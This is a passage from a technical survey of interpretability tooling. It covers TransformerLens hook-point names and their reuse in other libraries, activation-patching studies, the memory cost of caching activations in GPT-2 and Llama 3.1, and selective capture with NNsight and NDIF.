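TransformerLens was designed for models that generate text. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to search models. Some of these models encode a query and a document separately and compare the two vectors, while others process both texts together. With either type, users can access the named sites through `model.hook_dict` and patch the residual stream, attention outputs, MLPs or individual heads.

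As a demonstration, Parry and colleagues added query words to 1,000 texts sampled across relevance grades, then patched each head. They reported results for texts that people had judged highly relevant. In the model that reads the query and text together, several heads responded consistently, mostly in the final layers. In the model that encodes them separately, the response was spread over many heads. The library's methods could transfer to a different kind of model, although they describe their analysis as preliminary.

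candle-mi, an interpretability library in the programming language Rust, copies the names without using TransformerLens's code. Its documentation describes its hook points as mirroring the TransformerLens convention, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` means the same thing in both. It has 12 sites for each transformer layer. These correspond to the 17 active ones in GPT-2 small without z and the four LayerNorm values. Users who need z can calculate it from the saved attention pattern and value vectors.

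The candle-mi copy of the TransformerLens names isn't exact. The hook point called `attn.hook_attn_scores` in TransformerLens is `attn.hook_scores` in candle-mi. If a user pastes in the TransformerLens name, candle-mi accepts it as a custom hook point without raising an error. An edit attached to that name may then never run, and changing the scores would appear to have no effect.

candle-mi also extends the naming style to RWKV, a type of model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using ordinary attention. Its names include `blocks.5.rwkv.hook_state` and `blocks.5.rwkv.hook_effective_attn`. The second holds a grid with the same axes as an attention pattern, but the library derives it by working out how much each earlier position contributes to each later one. The familiar shape makes plotting easy, but a researcher can't assume that the model itself uses these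 numbers as attention weights.

### Two 2026 studies with their own sites

Other researchers work without the library. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied Qwen3 models that can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly. Some prompts asked for exact details, such as an answer without commas, and others required planning, such as reaching a minimum number of words. When the model followed an instruction in only one mode, Senthil Kumar saved activations from the successful run's prompt and patched them into the failed run.

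The study used plain PyTorch hooks and explicitly avoided TransformerLens so that the code would work on similar Hugging Face models without a rewrite. Of 156 failures on exact details, 52% were fixed by at least one attention or MLP patch, compared with only 31% of 59 planning failures. Within each model and type of instruction, the average success rates of attention and MLP patches differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Each patch replaced a layer's output at every prompt position that the two runs shared, so the experiment can't show which head or token carried the useful information.

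In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) examined how models recover from damaged prompts. They trained small attention-only models on number sequences and tested five larger language models. In the ten-layer small model, patching a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect.

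The two studies' sites correspond roughly to TransformerLens names:

| TransformerLens site | Senthil Kumar | Garg and Beck's small models |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_attn_out` | Output of `self_attn` | Output of `self_attention` |
| `hook_mlp_out` | Output of `mlp` | No MLPs |
| `hook_resid_post` | Output of the whole block | Output of the whole layer, after LayerNorm |
| `attn.hook_z` | Not saved | Not saved |

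The residual stream is where the match breaks down. Garg and Beck use "residual-stream activations" for values that have already passed through LayerNorm. GPT-2 normalizes only a copy of the stream, but their small models normalize the sum itself and pass the result to the next layer:

GPT-2, without MLPs: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ

Garg and Beck's small models: hₗ₊₁ = LayerNorm(hₗ + aₗ)

Here aₗ is the attention output of layer l. To see the difference, suppose the first two layers divide by 2 and 4, and ignore LayerNorm's other steps. After both layers, the small model holds

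(h₀ + a₀) / 8 + a₁ / 4

In the small models, the first attention output has been divided twice and the second only once, so direct logit attribution would need different divisors for different layers. In GPT-2, the residual stream would hold x₀ + a₀ + a₁, with no division until a later component reads it.

Garg and Beck's term is defensible because the next layer takes the normalized vector as input and adds its output to that same vector. They also state clearly in their supplement that the values come after LayerNorm. But someone repeating the experiment on GPT-2 would have to choose between `hook_resid_post`, which holds the running sum, and the next block's `ln1.hook_normalized`, which holds the input to its attention layer. The choice matters most when comparing vector lengths. It has less effect on cosine similarity, one of the study's main measures, because cosine similarity ignores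 length, but LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scale can still change the result.

Senthil Kumar's code has a different problem with sites. It includes an option for patching one head by replacing a block of neighboring coordinates in the attention layer's output. By that stage, the output matrix has already mixed the heads. For example, suppose two heads have z values of 3 and 1 and write in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer's output is

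3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2)

Both heads contributed to both coordinates, so replacing the first coordinate doesn't isolate the first head. The study's main results come from patches to whole layer outputs, so they don't depend on this option. This mistake is harder to make in TransformerLens, because `hook_z` has a separate axis for heads and `hook_attn_out` doesn't.

### Did the library cause the shared vocabulary?

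Researchers might have adopted the same terms without TransformerLens. The QK and OV matrices appeared in Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper, before EasyTransformer existed, and Wang and colleagues credit their notation to that paper. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use W_QK and W_OV throughout their description of attention in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. They credit the underlying rearrangement to Elhage and colleagues and to a 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues.

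Wang and colleagues define the OV matrix as W_O W_V, the order used in the 2021 paper, but the QK matrix as W_Q W_Kᵀ, the order used in the library. Ferrando and colleagues use the library's order for both. These matches with the library could reflect time spent with its code, but anyone who writes activations as rows would arrive at the same formulas. The primer also marks the residual stream between attention and the MLP with "mid", as in `hook_resid_mid`, though that is an obvious choice for a midpoint.

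The evidence from software is stronger. ACDC, edge attribution patching and MechIR all build on TransformerLens, and candle-mi copies the names, according to its own documentation. Parry and colleagues also credit much of the progress in interpreting language models to open tools and tutorials such as TransformerLens. They built an extension of the library, so their view isn't independent, but they were well placed to know what its users needed.

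The early cases aren't independent either. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the 2022 circuit study, the ACDC paper and the edge attribution paper, and the first two acknowledge feedback from Neel Nanda. Their shared methods could have spread through a small group of colleagues even if each paper had used different software.

The two 2026 studies suggest which sites researchers would have studied if TransformerLens had not existed. Senthil Kumar chose attention outputs, MLP outputs and block outputs without using it, and Garg and Beck chose similar sites. These are natural choices because they are where a transformer's main parts meet, and ordinary PyTorch hooks can reach them. The library probably mattered more for experiments on separate queries, keys, values and head results, which take extra work to extract from ordinary model code.

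On balance, the 2021 paper deserves most of the credit for the concepts and the matrix notation, and TransformerLens for making detailed experiments easy to run and repeat. This judgment rests on individual cases, which can't show what share of interpretability papers use the names. Download or citation counts wouldn't show this either, because someone can use TransformerLens only to load a model, or copy its names without installing it.

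### What a fixed list makes easy, and what it can hide

TransformerLens's *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* describes the model as having a hook point on "every interesting activation". Researchers who use these hook points rely on an earlier decision about which activations are interesting.

Shared names mainly help researchers compare results. Researchers can score ACDC's results against the 2022 circuit only because both describe GPT-2 small in terms of the same heads. A fixed list of sites also lets a researcher loop over all of them, including those where nobody expects to find anything. For example, Conmy and colleagues found a role for head 1.0 that the original Python documentation circuit had left out.

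Agreement between two studies is weaker evidence when both use the same units. To compare ACDC with the 2022 circuit, Conmy and colleagues had to convert the circuit's groups of heads into individual edges. They linked every head in one group to every head in any group it fed into, then added all the connections between those heads and the MLPs. The resulting reference circuit had 1,041 edges. Many of these were assumptions, because Wang and colleagues had never patched the MLPs, so an algorithm could lose points for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge.

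A single site can also carry several kinds of information. The four heads that steer the name movers write two signals into the same output, one identifying the repeated name and the other giving the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them with prompts that changed one signal and kept the other, and found that the position signal had the larger effect. Patching the full output of head 8.6 would change both signals, so no choice of hook name could have revealed this difference.

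The opposite problem arises when several sites do the same job. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A sweep that removes one head at a time can therefore underestimate important heads and miss the backups entirely. Garg and Beck similarly found that disabling the attention patterns of up to all eight heads in any one layer of their ten-layer model left its accuracy on damaged sequences close to normal, on average.

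The individual numbers in a tensor aren't always meaningful units either. Ferrando and colleagues explain this with a network that multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and W₂. Rotating the values in between changes every number there, but reversing the rotation inside W₂ leaves the output the same:

x W₁ W₂ = (x W₁ O)(O⁻¹ W₂)

A function such as GELU between the two matrices removes this freedom because it acts on each number separately. Researchers therefore have some reason to look for meaning in single neurons at `mlp.hook_post`, but less reason to look for it in single coordinates at `hook_resid_post`, where a meaningful feature may be a direction spread across all 768 numbers.

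## What caching every activation costs in memory

On short prompts, saving every named site in GPT-2 small takes little memory. The 33-token sentence in the TransformerLens notebook needs about 25 MB for all 208 entries. At the model's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes 1.93 GB, which is 78 times as much memory for 31 times as many tokens. In models with billions of parameters, a full cache can be larger than the model itself. The notebook warns that a full cache can be "prohibitively expensive" with larger models, larger batches or longer sequences, but gives no figures. Researchers can estimate the cache's size from the shapes of its entries before running the model.

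### Counting the numbers in a GPT-2 block

Let d be the width of the residual stream, P the number of positions, H the number of heads and L the number of layers. Most sites hold a whole number of width-d vectors for each token:

- The residual stream has three sites (`pre`, `mid` and `post`), which makes 3d.
- The two normalized copies add 2d.
- Queries, keys, values and z add 4d, because 12 heads of 64 numbers make 768.
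- The attention output and the MLP output add 2d.
- The MLP neurons, before and after GELU, add 8d, because the MLP is four times as wide as the stream.

The total is 19d per token, plus two single numbers for the LayerNorm scales.

The attention scores and the attention pattern grow differently. Each is a P × P table for every head, so together they hold 2HP² numbers. Adding the four hook points outside the blocks gives the full count:

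numbers saved = L × [P(19d + 2) + 2HP²] + P(3d + 1)

To get bytes, multiply by the number of prompts in the batch and then by 4 for 32-bit numbers or 2 for 16-bit numbers.

For GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens, the three parts are:

- Vectors and scales: 12 × 1,024 × 14,594 = 179 million
- Attention tables: 12 × 2 × 12 × 1,024² = 302 million
- Outside the blocks: 1,024 × 2,305 = 2.4 million

That makes 484 million numbers, or 1.93 GB in 32-bit. The model's 124 million weights take 0.50 GB, about a quarter as much. (TransformerLens's copy of the weights takes about 0.65 GB. Folding the final LayerNorm changes the unembedding matrix, which can then no longer share memory with the token embedding.)

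The attention tables take up more memory than all the other activations in the block combined when 2HP² exceeds 19dP, or when P exceeds 9.5 × d/H. Since d/H is the width of one head, this threshold is 9.5 × 64 = 608 tokens for GPT-2 small. Almost half of each table consists of masked entries for later positions, which use as much memory as the unmasked ones.

Batching prompts of different lengths also wastes memory. Padding extends every prompt to the length of the longest, and the attention tables grow with the square of the padded length. One long document in a batch of short questions can therefore account for most of the memory used, because each question's tables become as large as the document's.

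### What changes in Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 query heads of width 128 and an MLP width of 14,336. The 70B version has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 query heads and an MLP width of 28,672. The GPT-2 formula needs three changes for these models.

The first is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Both models have only eight key-value heads, so keys and values take 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers each per token. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), the library saves them at this smaller size and copies them to all the query heads only while it calculates the scores and z. Turning on `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` saves a separate copy for every query head, which at 2,048 tokens adds 1.2 GB to the 8B model's cache and 7.0 GB to the 70B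 model's.

Rotary position encoding adds two more sites, `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`. TransformerLens rotates the keys before expanding them, so `hook_rot_k` also needs only 1,024 numbers per token. These models have no position vectors to add to the stream, so they lack `hook_pos_embed`.

The third change is the gated MLP, which expands the stream twice, with separate matrices, instead of once. It passes one result (the gate) through a nonlinear function and multiplies it, number by number, by the other. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.joint_gate_up_mlp module*, `hook_pre` holds the gate, `hook_pre_linear` holds the second expansion and `hook_post` holds the product. A gated MLP therefore has three wide sites instead of two.

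With k for the combined width of the key-value heads and m for the width of the MLP, one Llama block saves

P(10d + 3k + 3m + 2) + 2HP²

For the 8B model, the bracket is 40,960 + 3,072 + 43,008 + 2 = 87,042 numbers per token, almost half of them from the MLP. For the 70B model, the total is 171,010. The attention tables take up more memory than everything else combined once the sequence exceeds about 1,360 tokens in the 8B model and 1,340 in the 70B model.

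The following table gives the results in gigabytes (billions of bytes) for one prompt, with 32-bit numbers for GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers for Llama:

| Site type | GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Llama 8B, 2,048 tokens | Llama 8B, 8,192 tokens | Llama 70B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.11 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Normalized copies | 0.08 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Queries, keys, values and z, with rotated copies | 0.15 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
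| Attention and MLP outputs | 0.08 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 0.30 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| Attention scores and pattern | 1.21 | 17.2 | 274.9 | 85.9 |
| Outside the blocks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Full cache, default settings** | **1.93** | **28.6** | **320.6** | **142.0** |
| Head results, if turned on | 0.45 | 17.2 | 68.7 | 171.8 |
| **Full cache with head results** | **2.39** | **45.8** | **389.4** | **313.8** |
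| Model weights, for comparison | 0.50 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 141.1 |

At 2,048 tokens, the 8B model's cache is 1.8 times the size of its weights, and the two would fit together on one 80 GB GPU. At 8,192 tokens, the cache and weights together need 337 GB. Quadrupling the number of tokens makes the attention tables 16 times larger, so they make up 86% of the cache at 8,192 tokens.

For the 70B model at 2,048 tokens, the cache and the weights are almost the same size. Loading the weights in 4-bit would cut them to about 35 GB, but the cache would stay at 142 GB because the activations remain in 16-bit.

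The key-value cache used for generating text is far smaller. NVIDIA puts it at about 40 GB for a 128,000-token context in Llama 3 70B, which has the same dimensions. A full activation cache for only 2,048 tokens is more than three times that size. At 128,000 tokens, the attention tables alone would take roughly 350 TB.

### Head results cost more than their size suggests

Turning on `use_attn_result` makes the model save one vector of width d for every head at every position. This adds LPHd numbers, or 17.2 GB for the 8B model at 2,048 tokens and 171.8 GB for the 70B model.

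In the 8B model, the head results take as much memory as the attention tables because of the chosen prompt length. For each head and token, the two tables hold 2P numbers on a prompt of P tokens and the head result holds d. Here both counts are 4,096. Head results take more memory than the tables on prompts shorter than d/2 tokens and less on longer ones. In the 70B model, the two are equal at 4,096 tokens.

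This extra memory holds no new information. A head result is z times a fixed matrix, so in the 8B model its 4,096 numbers can be recalculated from the weights and the 128 saved numbers in z. MLP neurons are a more extreme case, because each neuron's contribution to the stream is a single number times a fixed vector. Saving these contributions for every neuron in GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens would take 116 GB. According to the TransformerLens manual, the library calculates neuron results on request instead of caching them because they take little compute but a lot of memory.

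Head results also need a large temporary tensor. The attention code from TransformerLens produces them with this line:

```python
unhooked_result = (z * w).sum(-2)
```

PyTorch normally finishes the multiplication before it starts the sum. The intermediate tensor has a separate entry for every combination of position, head, coordinate of z and coordinate of the stream, so it is larger than the layer's head results by a factor equal to the head width. For one layer of the 8B model at 2,048 tokens, that is

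2,048 × 32 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 68.7 GB

This and the 16.1 GB of weights would not fit on an 80 GB GPU, so the run would fail in the first layer, while the cache was still nearly empty. In the 70B model, a single layer would need 275 GB. An ordinary matrix multiplication for each head would produce the same vectors without the large intermediate tensor.

With `use_split_qkv_input`, the 8B model copies the residual stream 32 times per layer for the queries and eight times each for the keys and values, which also adds 25.8 GB to the cache at 2,048 tokens.

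### Why measured memory differs from the sum

The estimates add up the sizes of all the named tensors. Actual memory use can be lower than this sum but is more often higher.

#### Two names for one tensor

Hook points return what they receive, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` receive the same tensor. If the caching function stores a reference to that tensor, both cache entries point to the same memory. In a rotary model, `hook_embed` and `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` can also share memory, because TransformerLens uses the token embedding directly as the start of the residual stream.

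The saving is small. It comes to 35 MB for GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens, 0.54 GB for the 8B model at 2,048 and 2.7 GB for the 70B model, which is less than 2% of the cache in each case. The following code compares the sum over names with the memory that the tensors occupy:

```python
by_name = sum(t.numel() * t.element_size() for t in cache.values())

storages = [t.untyped_storage() for t in cache.values()]
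in_memory = sum({s.data_ptr(): s.nbytes() for s in storages}.values())
```

Shared storage can also waste memory. Suppose a researcher keeps only the last position of one residual stream tensor and deletes the rest of the cache:

```python
last = cache["resid_post", 5][:, -1]
del cache
```

For the 8B model, `last` holds 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB. But a slice is a view of the original tensor, so all 16.8 MB stay in memory. Adding `.clone()` to the first line copies the slice, which lets PyTorch release the original.

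TransformerLens' newer interface to native implementations has more cases where two names refer to the same tensor. In the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block` module, `hook_resid_pre` is an alias for the block's `hook_in`, and `hook_resid_post` for its `hook_out`, so adding up sizes by name could count these tensors twice.

A full cache in that interface can also contain fewer activations. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*, a gated MLP's inner hooks run only in compatibility mode with processed weights. Otherwise, hooks capture only the MLP's input and output. Without the three inner tensors, the 8B model's cache would be 5.6 GB smaller at 2,048 tokens.

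#### Moving the cache

Researchers often move a finished cache to main memory with `cache.to("cpu")`. This TransformerLens method builds a new dictionary by moving the entries one at a time, so two names that shared a tensor on the GPU each end up with their own copy. The old dictionary remains in memory until the new one is complete, so GPU memory use doesn't fall during the move. If another variable still refers to one of the original tensors, that tensor stays on the GPU afterwards.

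Even a successful move off the GPU may appear to free nothing, because PyTorch keeps released GPU memory in reserve for quick reuse. As a result, the figures in `nvidia-smi`, the standard monitoring tool, usually don't reflect true use, according to PyTorch's documentation. `torch.cuda.memory_allocated()` counts only the memory that tensors are using. Figures can also differ because some tools count in units of 1,024³ bytes, in which the 8B model's 28.6 GB appears as 26.7.

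#### Gradients

Unless the user turns off gradient tracking, PyTorch keeps whatever it would need for a backward pass. According to PyTorch's documentation, a tensor saved for the backward pass shares its storage with the original, so this doesn't double the cache's memory use. The extra memory is taken up by intermediate tensors that have no hook point.

In the attention code, for example, one line after the softmax replaces invalid entries in the pattern with zeros, which creates a new tensor. The hook point receives this new tensor, but PyTorch needs the softmax's original output to calculate a gradient, so it keeps a third table for every layer, along with a record of which entries were invalid. For the 8B model at 2,048 tokens, these take another 12.9 GB.

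PyTorch holds this memory for as long as anything computed from it exists. TransformerLens warns against saving the loss from each run in a list, since every loss tensor keeps all the activations behind it in memory. A loop over 100 prompts could hold 100 sets of activations when only the 100 loss values are needed. Calling `.item()` on each loss returns an ordinary number that can be stored instead, and the TransformerLens notebook avoids the problem by turning gradient tracking off at the start.

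Setting `incl_bwd=True` adds a gradient of the same shape to the cache for each activation, so the 8B model's cache at 2,048 tokens grows from 28.6 GB to about 57 GB. The backward pass also computes a gradient for every weight unless the user has turned this off, and these gradients take another 16.1 GB.

#### Temporary tensors, masks and number formats

A run also needs memory for tensors that are never cached. The line that replaces invalid entries creates a tensor of zeros and a boolean tensor while the softmax output is still in memory. For one layer of the 8B model at 8,192 tokens, those three tensors take 10.7 GB. PyTorch can reuse this space for the next layer, so it raises peak memory use but doesn't accumulate across layers. The logits, which are also not cached, take 0.53 GB at 2,048 positions with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

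Each attention layer in TransformerLens also keeps its own mask, a square table that marks which positions can attend to which. The mask takes one byte per entry and covers the maximum length set for the model, however short the prompt is. At 8,192 positions, the 8B model's masks together take 2.1 GB. At the 131,072 positions that Llama 3.1 supports, one layer's mask would take 17.2 GB. The code can start with a shorter maximum and extend the mask when a longer prompt arrives.

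The estimates for Llama assume two bytes per number, but model code often calculates normalization in 32-bit to limit rounding errors. If hook points save the normalized stream before the code converts it back to 16-bit, those activations take twice the space. At 2,048 tokens, this adds 1.1 GB for the 8B model and 5.4 GB for the 70B model.

#### Several GPUs

The 2026 TransformerLens code, unlike the version in the demo notebook, can split a model across GPUs by giving each one a run of consecutive blocks. According to the manual, each saved activation stays by default on the GPU that holds its layer, so the cache is split the same way as the weights.

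Split across four GPUs, the 70B model at 2,048 tokens would need about 35 GB of weights and 36 GB of cache on each. That leaves only about 9 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else. The code has to copy the residual stream when it crosses from one GPU to the next, so the two hook names on either side of the crossing no longer share a tensor.

Because of all these effects, a short trial run is a better guide than the formula alone. The cache has one part that grows with P and another that grows with P², so measurements at two lengths are enough to separate them. If M(P) is the memory added by caching a prompt of P tokens, then

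M(2P) − 2M(P) = 2 × (the part of M(P) that grows with P²)

For the 8B model, the formula predicts 10.0 GB at 1,024 tokens, with 4.3 GB for the tables and 5.7 GB for everything else. At 2,048 tokens, the tables take four times as much memory and the rest takes twice as much, for a total of 28.6 GB. At 4,096 tokens, the tables would take 16 times as much as at 1,024 and the rest four times as much, for a total of about 92 GB.

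### The conflict with fused attention

Normal use of these models doesn't require the full attention tables. A fused attention kernel, such as FlashAttention, combines the scores, the softmax and the averaging of value vectors in one GPU operation and never writes out the tables in full.

At first sight the softmax seems to rule this out, because each weight depends on the sum over the whole row. The kernel gets around this by reading the row in pieces and correcting its earlier work as it goes. For each query, it keeps the largest score so far (M), a running sum of exponentials (S) and a running weighted sum of value vectors (o). When it reaches a new score s with value vector v, it updates them as follows:

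M′ = max(M, s)

S′ = e^(M − M′) S + e^(s − M′)

o′ = e^(M − M′) o + e^(s − M′) v

After the last score, z = o / S. Real kernels process many scores at once, but the calculation is the same.

In the earlier "Hello world" example, the scores at "world" were 1 and 3. After the first score, M = 1, S = 1 and o is the value vector of "Hello". The second score raises M to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sums by e^−2, or 0.135. Now S = 1.135, and o is 0.135 times the first value vector plus the second. Dividing o by S gives the value vectors weights of 0.12 and 0.88, the same as the ordinary softmax, and the kernel has produced z without storing the row of weights.

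For one layer of the 8B model at 8,192 tokens, z takes 67 MB and the two tables take 8.6 GB. Fused kernels can also save some memory on grouped keys and values. According to *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API*, PyTorch's basic attention code copies them to match the number of query heads, while its FlashAttention version doesn't need to.

Researchers can't use the fused kernel if they want to read or edit `hook_attn_scores` or `hook_pattern`, because those tensors must exist in full when the hook function runs. The unfused calculation also adds numbers in a different order, so its output in 16-bit precision can differ slightly from the fused kernel's. This matters when comparing results from a hooked model with those from the same model run normally.

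`HookedTransformer` calculates the two tables with ordinary matrix multiplication and softmax in every layer instead of using the fused kernel, even when the tables are left out of the cache and no hook function is attached. Leaving them out does let PyTorch discard each layer's tables before it builds the next, so the 8B model at 8,192 tokens no longer needs 275 GB for them. But each layer still needs memory for its own tables and the temporary tensors around them, and that memory quadruples each time the prompt doubles in length.

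## Capturing less, 2021 to 2026: how experiments on large models avoid a full cache

Elhage and colleagues considered having Garçon save every activation so that researchers could look up any of them after a run, but decided against it because the full set from a large model would be an enormous amount of data. The tradeoff was an interface they call "flexible but somewhat unwieldy".

TransformerLens instead caches all hooked activations by default, for convenience, according to its main demo. A researcher who notices something odd in a small model's attention pattern can then check the value vectors without another run. Caching everything can fill a GPU's memory when the model has billions of parameters.

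The caching approaches of Garcon and TransformerLens differ only in their defaults. Anthropic also had a simpler wrapper, `easy_garcon`, for exploring how a model processes a single text, and TransformerLens can save selected activations on request.

### Choosing names, layers and positions

The `names_filter` argument of `run_with_cache` accepts one name, a list of names or a filter function. The following code keeps the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before the first block and after each of the 32 blocks:

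```python
wanted = ["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]
wanted += [f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_post" for layer in range(32)]
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=wanted)
```

In 16-bit precision, these 33 states take 33 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.27 MB per token. On a 2,048-token prompt, a full cache takes about 14 MB per token, or 52 times as much. At 8,192 tokens, the full cache takes 39 MB per token because of the attention tables, while the residual stream still takes 0.27 MB.

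| Kept from Llama 3.1 8B at 2,048 tokens | Memory |
|---|---|
| Everything | 28.6 GB |
| Everything except attention scores and patterns | 11.4 GB |
| The 33 residual stream states | 0.55 GB |
| Everything, at the last position only | 14 MB |
| The 33 residual stream states, at the last position only | 0.27 MB |

Adding `hook_resid_mid` from every block raises storage to 0.53 MB per token and makes it possible to recover every attention and MLP output by subtraction. The results are approximate because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If a coordinate of the residual stream is 300 and attention adds 0.6, the stored sum is still 300, and the subtraction gives zero.

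Some analyses also need small extra tensors. Direct logit attribution needs `ln_final.hook_scale` on the list, because TransformerLens's method for applying LayerNorm to a stack of saved vectors uses the cached scale. This tensor holds one number per token.

A filter reduces what the program stores but not what the model computes. To save computation as well, a researcher can stop the run early. The main demo does this to get the first layer's attention patterns from GPT-2 small:

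```python
name = "blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    tokens, names_filter=[name], stop_at_layer=1
)
```

The model runs only block 0, because `stop_at_layer` gives the first block to skip. In the demo, which uses a 33-token sentence, the resulting pattern is identical to the one from a full run. The saved tensor takes 52 KB, compared with about 25 MB for all activations. Stopping early produces no logits, and it saves little when the activation of interest is in a late layer. In that case, `return_type=None` at least skips calculating the logits.

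The reference page for `run_with_cache` also lists a `pos_slice` argument, which keeps only selected positions. Keeping only the last position shrinks each head's attention table to one row. But as noted earlier, a slice can keep the whole original tensor in memory.

Lower precision also helps. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit halves the 8B model's full cache, from 57 GB to 28.6 GB. If the model already runs in 16-bit, its activations are mostly in that format, so reducing the cache further this way requires 8-bit precision or less.

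### Moving activations to main memory

Setting `device="cpu"` in `run_with_cache` copies each activation to main memory as the model produces it, so the GPU never has to hold the whole cache. Calling `cache.to("cpu")` after a run helps only if the whole cache fitted on the GPU during the run.

The copying takes time. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, measured it with their library for hooking models that are split across GPUs. Their test model had 32 linear layers of width 4,096 on four A100 GPUs, with a hook on every layer:

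| Setup | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.12 |
| Hooks that collect each full activation from the four GPUs | 0.40 |
| The same, with a copy to main memory | 6.07 |
| The same, with a copy to pinned main memory | 2.63 |

Pinned memory is memory that the operating system will not move, so the GPU can copy into it faster. Even so, the run took 21 times as long as one without hooks. The test model had no attention layers and did little work between copies, so the slowdown in a real transformer could be smaller.

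Analysis is also slower on the CPU. Methods that combine activations with weights, such as `compute_head_results`, fail if the cache is in main memory and the model is still on the GPU.

### Reducing the data inside the hook

Researchers often need only a summary of the activations. In the induction test described earlier, for example, the hook function reads attention patterns with 14.4 million entries in total and keeps only 144 averages, one per head. Choi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, using four GPUs, and found likely induction heads in the middle layers.

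Garçon could do this kind of reduction on the server. To learn what a neuron responds to, Anthropic's researchers ran up to millions of texts through a model and looked for the tokens that activated the neuron most. The probe function kept a running list of the top ten for each neuron. According to Elhage and colleagues, sending all the activations back to the researcher would have been orders of magnitude slower.

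A simple version of this in TransformerLens looks like this:

```python
best = {}

def keep_top(neurons, hook):
    values = neurons.flatten(0, 1)
    if hook.name in best:
        values = torch.cat([best[hook.name], values])
    best[hook.name] = values.topk(10, dim=0).values
```

Attached to `mlp.hook_post` in every layer of GPT-2 small, it keeps 368,640 numbers, or 1.5 MB, however much text the model reads. Storing every neuron's value for a billion tokens would take 147 TB. (A useful version would also record which token produced each value.)

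The drawback is that the researcher has to know the question in advance. For example, the top ten values can't show how often a neuron is weakly active, and finding out would require another pass through all the text.

### NNsight: saving only marked values

NNsight is a library that makes saving on request part of how people write experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a "tracing context", a block of code that the library records first and runs later. This example measures the length of one residual stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B:

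```python
with lm.trace("Hello world"):
    resid = lm.model.layers[16].output[0]
    size = resid[:, -1].norm().save()
```

Inside the block, `resid` is only a placeholder. NNsight records that the program will take a layer's output, select the last position and calculate a norm. When the block ends, NNsight attaches a PyTorch hook to that layer and runs the model. The recorded steps run as soon as the layer finishes, and NNsight then removes the hook.

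NNsight counts how many recorded steps still need each value and frees the value's memory when the count reaches zero. For the selected vector, that happens once the norm has been computed. `.save()` adds a step that never finishes, so the count for `size` never reaches zero, and the researcher has only that number after the run. A researcher who forgets `.save()` has to run the model again, but can run out of memory by forgetting a filter in TransformerLens.

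The same block can change activations. In one of the paper's examples, a single line of code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in one MLP to 10 on the prompt "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

Because NNsight has the full definition of an experiment before it starts, it can check tensor shapes without running the real model. In NNsight, an edit cannot depend on anything the model computes after the edited point, so copying a late activation into an early layer takes two runs. A "session" can group these runs so that the second uses values from the first.

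### NDIF: sending the experiment to the model

Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the recorded experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. The server runs the experiment there and returns only the saved values. In one of the paper's tests, the connection carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, downloading the 8B model's full cache for 2,048 tokens instead would take about eight minutes.

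Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over many people's computers. The two took similar times for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching because Petals had to send the residual stream to the researcher's machine for editing and then back.

Garçon also ran experiments on a server, but it accepted arbitrary Python code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe for sharing and say that each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. But Elhage and colleagues describe several users sharing one server, with separate recordings for each connection. Running arbitrary code on a shared server is reasonable among colleagues who trust one another, but a public service needs tighter limits. NDIF accepts only a restricted set of recorded operations and doesn't let users alter the shared weights.

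Users still have to wait for one another. In a test with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because the server ran each request separately.

### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight against TransformerLens and two other hooking libraries, baukit and pyvene. Each library patched activations for a batch of 32 indirect-object prompts on a machine with four H100 GPUs. All times are in seconds:

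| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma 7B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

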